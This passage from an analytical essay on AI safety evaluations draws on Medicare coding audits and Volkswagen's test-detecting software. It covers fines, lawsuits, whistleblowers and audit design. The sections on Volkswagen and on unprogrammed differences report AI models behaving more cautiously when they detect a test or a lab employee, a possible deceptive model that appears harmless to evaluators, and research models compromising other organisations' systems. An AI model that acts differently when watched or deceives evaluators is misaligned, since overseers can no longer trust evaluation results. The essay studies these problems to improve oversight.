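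Insiders were essential in the case against Kaiser Permanente. In January 2026 its affiliates agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations that they pressed doctors to add diagnoses to patients' records after a visit, sometimes more than a year later. The government alleged that this produced about half a million diagnoses between 2009 and 2018, worth around $1 billion. Kaiser did not admit liability, so the settlement doesn't establish how many diagnoses were false. Kaiser's chart reviews looked unusually balanced in KFF's data for 2022, but those data came from after the alleged conduct and covered a different way of adding diagnoses. People who had worked at Kaiser could describe the pressure on doctors, which investigators could not have found by comparing payment records.

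The settlement is less impressive as a deterrent. If the allegations were correct, Kaiser repaid only a little over half of what it gained, years after the first whistleblower sued in 2013. An insurer that expected these terms would profit even if it was certain to be caught. The government may have been right to settle, given the risk of losing at trial, but the threat of triple damages deters much less if companies expect to repay closer to half of their gains.

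### Fines of a million dollars

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. New York's RAISE Act sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even a developer at the laws' $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than California's maximum fine for one violation.

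With the 25% chance of detection assumed earlier, California's maximum fine of $1 million has an expected cost of $250,000. It would take more than 80 such fines to deter the developer that stood to gain $20 million from an early release, and a misleading system card might contain several violations but is unlikely to contain that many.

Even the $250,000 overstates the expected cost of most gaming, because after an inflated number is detected, the attorney general would still have to show that the developer's choice falls outside SB 53's good-faith exemption. If that succeeded in one detected case out of five, the expected cost would fall to $50,000. A developer whose results were inflated by a careless grader might pay nothing.

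These fines could still enforce inexpensive duties, such as publishing a framework or filing an incident report on time. An official finding that a company misled the public could also drive away customers or prompt other lawsuits. If a law let a regulator hold back a model until someone independent had repeated a faulty test, the regulator could remove the gain directly. For a company whose main reward is an earlier release, a few months' delay would probably matter far more than $1 million.

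Much larger fines could do harm if they applied whenever a test showed that a model was dangerous, because developers would then have a reason to run fewer tests. The penalty should instead depend on whether the developer hid or distorted the result. A developer that promptly reports a dangerous result should fare better than one whose auditor discovers it, even though both may need to delay their models.

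### Lawsuits over safety claims

Older laws may cost developers more than the new AI laws. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate suits against OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they accuse the company of endangering children, misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Some also ask the courts to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and would keep working with the states.

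No court has yet decided these allegations. As Xinhua describes them, they concern ChatGPT's design and OpenAI's assurances to consumers more than any particular safety metric. But the same consumer protection laws could apply to a misleading score if a company used it to sell a product. The states can also ask for much more than $1 million. Arizona, for example, allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total could be large if a court counted each affected customer as a separate violation.

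Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. That case was about harm from social media, so it is weak evidence of what a misreported test would cost. But even a 1% chance of paying $18 billion has an expected cost of $180 million, nine times the $20 million gain in the example.

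Securities law is stricter still. When a company sells shares to the public, investors can sue it over a materially false or misleading statement in its registration document, even if the mistake was innocent. A mistake in what Anthropic's amended filing says about its research threshold is therefore much riskier for the company than a mistake in a risk report. The US Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion in a registration document can also mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis. If the filing said that progress had "not yet" doubled, without mentioning serious internal doubts, it might be open to challenge on that ground.

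Suppose a developer sells $20 billion of shares and their price falls by 5% when a false safety claim comes to light. Investors could seek up to $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum fine. But this rule protects people who lose money on shares, and a false claim about a serious danger may not affect the share price until somebody has been hurt. The rule also doesn't apply to developers that don't sell shares to the public.

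### Three dismissed researchers

Lawsuits and fines both depend on someone learning what happened, and employees are the most likely to know. Sinkewicz relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff who had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 1 October 2026).

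The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, later published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on how to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

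OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It described a breach of trust but did not say what the researchers had shared.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes briefing an evaluator can still reveal something the company has good reason to protect, such as another customer's data or a security weakness, and OpenAI may be unable to describe the material without disclosing it. But a company that wanted to discourage awkward conversations could give the same explanation, and the public evidence doesn't show which account is closer to the truth. The researchers say the dismissals have already made colleagues more reluctant to speak freely. If so, evaluators will learn less from staff even if the dismissals were justified.

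California's SB 53 gives whistleblower protection only to employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who told METR about a discarded test run might have no protection under SB 53.

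SB 53 also doesn't give whistleblowers a share of any fine. Even 30% of a $1 million fine would be poor compensation for losing a job at a leading AI company. By comparison, the whistleblowers in the Kaiser case were due about $95 million. The closest equivalent for AI staff is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million but covers only violations of securities law.

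A developer could reduce the risk for its staff by agreeing in writing, before an assessment begins, on what they may tell the evaluator, and by letting someone outside management decide disputed cases. An engineer could then explain why a test run disappeared without guessing whether the answer was confidential.

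## Where does the comparison with health care fail?

Medicare's auditors can usually settle whether a diagnosis was justified by reading the patient's medical records, as federal auditors did with the 97 suspicious stroke diagnoses. Many AI safety tests have no agreed right answer. If a model answers a question about poisons with a general account of how they act, two competent graders can disagree about whether the answer helps a poisoner, with no record to settle it. Even an undisputed score can be hard to interpret. Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that a score of 90% may be excellent or merely good, depending on the test.

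A developer can defend a lenient grade as a judgement, which makes gaming easier. This room for judgement also weakens the evidence from chart audits, which treat a mismatch as a mistake. Suppose an auditor regrades 1,000 answers and disagrees with the developer on 80. If two independent auditors would disagree on 70, the 80 disagreements are poor evidence of lenient grading. An auditor of AI results therefore needs a second auditor for comparison, which roughly doubles the cost of grading.

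This difference is easy to exaggerate. Hospitals could bill pneumonia as a better-paid infection because doctors often struggled to tell the two apart. But some AI tests measure something definite, such as whether a model broke into the test server. An auditor with complete logs of those tests can verify the result more easily than a Medicare auditor can verify a diagnosis, because the Medicare auditor sees only what a doctor chose to write down.

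### Few developers and no price list

Health economists mostly found gaming by comparing large numbers of cases. Geruso and Layton compared counties, Shi compared neighbouring hospitals, and UnitedHealth's chart reviews looked odd next to Kaiser's balanced ones. Nobody can do the same with about a dozen AI developers that all run different tests, so a developer with suspiciously good results is harder to spot. Sampling transcripts within each report makes up for only part of this. But the small number of developers makes gaming harder in one respect, because a regulator could examine every major safety report each year, which Medicare could never do with its claims.

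Insurers know in advance what they will pay for each diagnosis, so Dafny could use those prices to show that hospitals were responding to money. A good safety result may bring an AI developer an earlier release, a better reputation or lighter legal duties, but outsiders can't easily put a price on any of these. That makes a study like Dafny's very difficult for AI. It also makes health care a weaker guide to penalties, because a regulator that wants a fine to exceed the gain from gaming has to guess the gain.

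Whether this makes gaming more or less likely probably depends on how close a result is to a threshold. An insurer earns money from almost every extra diagnosis that counts towards payment, so it can build a business around finding them. A developer gains little from improving a result that is far below a threshold, but it may be able to release a model if it moves a result from just above to just below. The English ambulance trusts, with their spike at eight minutes, are therefore a better guide than Medicare to where developers' results are likely to be distorted.

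Unlike insurers, developers also have a reason to measure honestly, because a dangerous model can harm the company that built it. Some may even benefit from an alarming result, since it advertises how capable their model is.

### Harm that nobody can repay

Medicare can pay first and check later, because it can usually demand the money back. It still expects to recover some payments from 2011 to 2013. An audit that late would be almost useless if a model had already helped someone release a virus. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

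Irreversible harm weakens deterrence, because a company that has caused a disaster may be unable to pay for it. It doesn't make a result easier to inflate. The health care findings on repayments and settlements therefore transfer least well, since those remedies work even when they come late. The evidence on patient safety transfers better because it also includes irreversible harm, such as the permanent loss of sight that patients in Bristol suffered after clinics delayed their appointments.

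### Tests that go out of date

CMS planned to begin auditing 2020 payments in early 2026. An AI developer would have replaced its models many times in that period. Even the annual audits in Illinois may sometimes cover a model that the developer no longer sells.

Tests can lose their value just as quickly. Gasser and colleagues note that OpenAI found it had accidentally mixed several standard benchmarks into GPT-4's training data. They expect every benchmark to become less informative once developers optimise for it, and propose that major ones expire unless someone shows they still measure the intended risk. Warning signs include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores and a gap between benchmark gains and results in real use.

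Frequent replacement of safety tests gives developers less time to learn each test's weaknesses. Medicare's experience suggests this time matters, since insurers' excess coding grew for several years after the 5.9% reduction took full effect. But replacement also removes the kind of trend that exposed gaming in health care. Green and Wintfeld could spot the jump in recorded lung disease in New York because hospitals reported the same category each year. If a developer uses new tests for every model, readers can't compare results over time, and they may not notice when the developer drops an inconvenient test. On balance, frequent replacement probably makes gaming easier.

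### How Volkswagen passed the laboratory test

An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a diseased kidney doesn't change because a doctor is examining it. The closest precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them.

Carmakers in the United States, like AI developers, test their own products. They send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats some tests in its own laboratory, choosing some cars at random and others because they seem risky. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) explains why these checks missed the fraud. They relied entirely on standard tests, in which a car on rollers follows a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software switched the pollution controls fully on when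 it detected a standard test and weakened them during normal driving, so the cars would pass however often the EPA repeated the test.

Outsiders exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit organisation, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University, who put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them around California. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported the results for nitrogen oxides, which have a legal limit of about 0.043 grams per kilometre:

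| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C (another maker) | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly rural route |

The researchers had checked the cars for faults before driving them, and they drove with warm engines, which normally pollute less than the cold engine at the start of the laboratory test. This made an innocent explanation less likely, but a study of three cars could not show how common the problem was or what caused it.

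Regulators had the power to investigate Volkswagen. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board did so, demanded an explanation and refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without one. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its cars contained the software. The board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* says the allegations covered about 482,000 cars sold in the United States, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. This was falsehood, because Volkswagen designed the software to cheat and hid it from the EPA. By January 2017 the Justice Department's case had led to $4.3 billion in penalties. The award for the road study was only about $69,000, according to conference slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

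The case weakens the evidence for random audits. An auditor who reruns a developer's test can catch a wrong score, but can't expose good behaviour that appears only during that test. The EPA has since added altered versions of its standard tests, new tests and on-road measurements. The EPA Office of Inspector General reports that these methods have caught at least one other manufacturer. It also warns that software which weakens pollution controls can result from poor design, so a difference between laboratory and road results does not by itself prove cheating.

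### When nobody programmed the difference

Engineers at Volkswagen had to write the software, so investigators had code to inspect and people to question. An AI model can learn to behave better in tests without anyone intending it, as Gasser and colleagues point out. There may then be no incriminating email or whistleblower, because nobody at the company knows.

*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce researchers gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that such recognition is no longer visible in newer models and that the field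 doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

The larger worry is a model that can both deceive people and recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that such a model could appear harmless to evaluators and behave differently after release. Surprise inspections are also less useful against a model than against a nursing home, because a home needs notice to bring in extra staff, while a model could change its behaviour as soon as it reads the question.

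Measuring behaviour in real use is the AI equivalent of a road test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected them. Steinhardt replied that sampling ordinary conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. That is a good reason to keep testing for rare dangers before release, but sampling could still reveal common faults that the tests missed.

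Anyone could buy a Volkswagen and drive it, but outsiders can't buy and run a model that a developer uses only internally. Holz argues in *Who checks what AI can do?* that the most important findings about advanced AI are also the hardest to verify. Holz's example is a series of incidents in which research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta compromised other organisations' systems. Holz says outsiders had no way to discover or reproduce these incidents. That may be slightly too strong, since Reuters found at least one OpenAI incident before the company disclosed it, but reproducing an incident would still require the developer's model and logs.

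### Is it too early for audits?

Some evaluators warn that their science lags behind what people are asking for, according to *AI assessors says current science hasn't caught up to the safety measures* (Huo and Inskeep, 2026). Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) summarise a workshop run by Brookings and Carnegie Mellon University in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* They say that many current practices are poorly suited to AI agents, which act over long periods and pursue open-ended goals.

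Krywko notes that there is still no standard for a rigorous AI audit. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs expertise matching every role in the development team, and that documents are of little use without access to the people who understand them. But Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called putting auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

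These critics' objections could support a delay, though none of them calls for one. A law that names a particular test may keep it in use long after it has stopped measuring the risk. Audits also occupy scarce experts who could be developing better methods. A favourable report based on weak tests may be worse than no report if it makes the public too confident.

These are good reasons not to rush into fixed pass marks or safety certificates, but much weaker reasons to delay disclosure. A developer can publish its methods, keep its logs and state what its tests could have missed before anyone agrees on the best test. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that test suites, thresholds and grading rules should be open to audit, because companies use them to make decisions such as whether to release a model.

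Logs can also become more useful as methods improve. An auditor in 2028 could use a better grader to regrade answers from 2026 if the developer had kept them. In health care, hospitals wrote bills to get paid, and years later Sanghavi and colleagues used them to count the falls that nursing homes had not reported.

Disclosure also has risks. Developers can train their models on published questions, and logs of weapons tests would be dangerous if someone stole them. These risks justify sealing some material until it is safe to share, but not discarding it. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries already want compulsory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

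### Audits as rituals

Better methods would not remove a more basic worry about audits, which the accounting scholar Michael Power set out in *The Audit Society* in 1997. Auditing had spread rapidly in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power argued that auditors often can't judge the quality of such work directly, so they check whether an organisation has quality-control procedures and can document that it follows them. The organisation becomes good at producing the documents, and the public is reassured without learning much about the work. Power called such audits "rituals of verification". Bogdanor wrote in a review, *In checking, we trust*, that it was difficult to disagree with the book's conclusion that more auditing was unlikely to bring greater transparency or democracy.

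Some of the new arrangements for AI look vulnerable to this criticism. The White House accord's audits of internal controls and Illinois's compliance audits could both produce long, favourable reports without anyone rerunning a safety test.

Pollution audits in Gujarat had become little more than a ritual, but the reports became much more accurate once researchers changed the rules for choosing, paying and checking auditors. Power's criticism therefore applies more to badly designed audits than to auditing in general.

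Independent re-checks are the most direct way to tell whether an audit is informative. It is also a good sign if auditors sometimes reach conclusions the company dislikes, or tell readers something the company's own report left out. METR's reviews of Anthropic did both. Even an accurate audit can become a ritual if nobody acts on it.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looked for such action after 449 outside evaluations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The evaluations contained 211 findings of possible safety hazards in identifiable models or developers, and 179 of these met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of those 179 (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

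These figures are worrying, but they don't show that companies ignored 86% of the serious findings. The researchers counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the evaluation. A company that quietly fixed a problem would be counted as having done nothing. But outsiders can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, so they can't judge whether the evaluation made anyone safer.

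A regulator could also test the auditors by having a developer place 20 misgraded transcripts among its records, then counting how many the auditors reported. If they approved the records without finding any, their approval of other records would be very weak evidence that those records were graded correctly.
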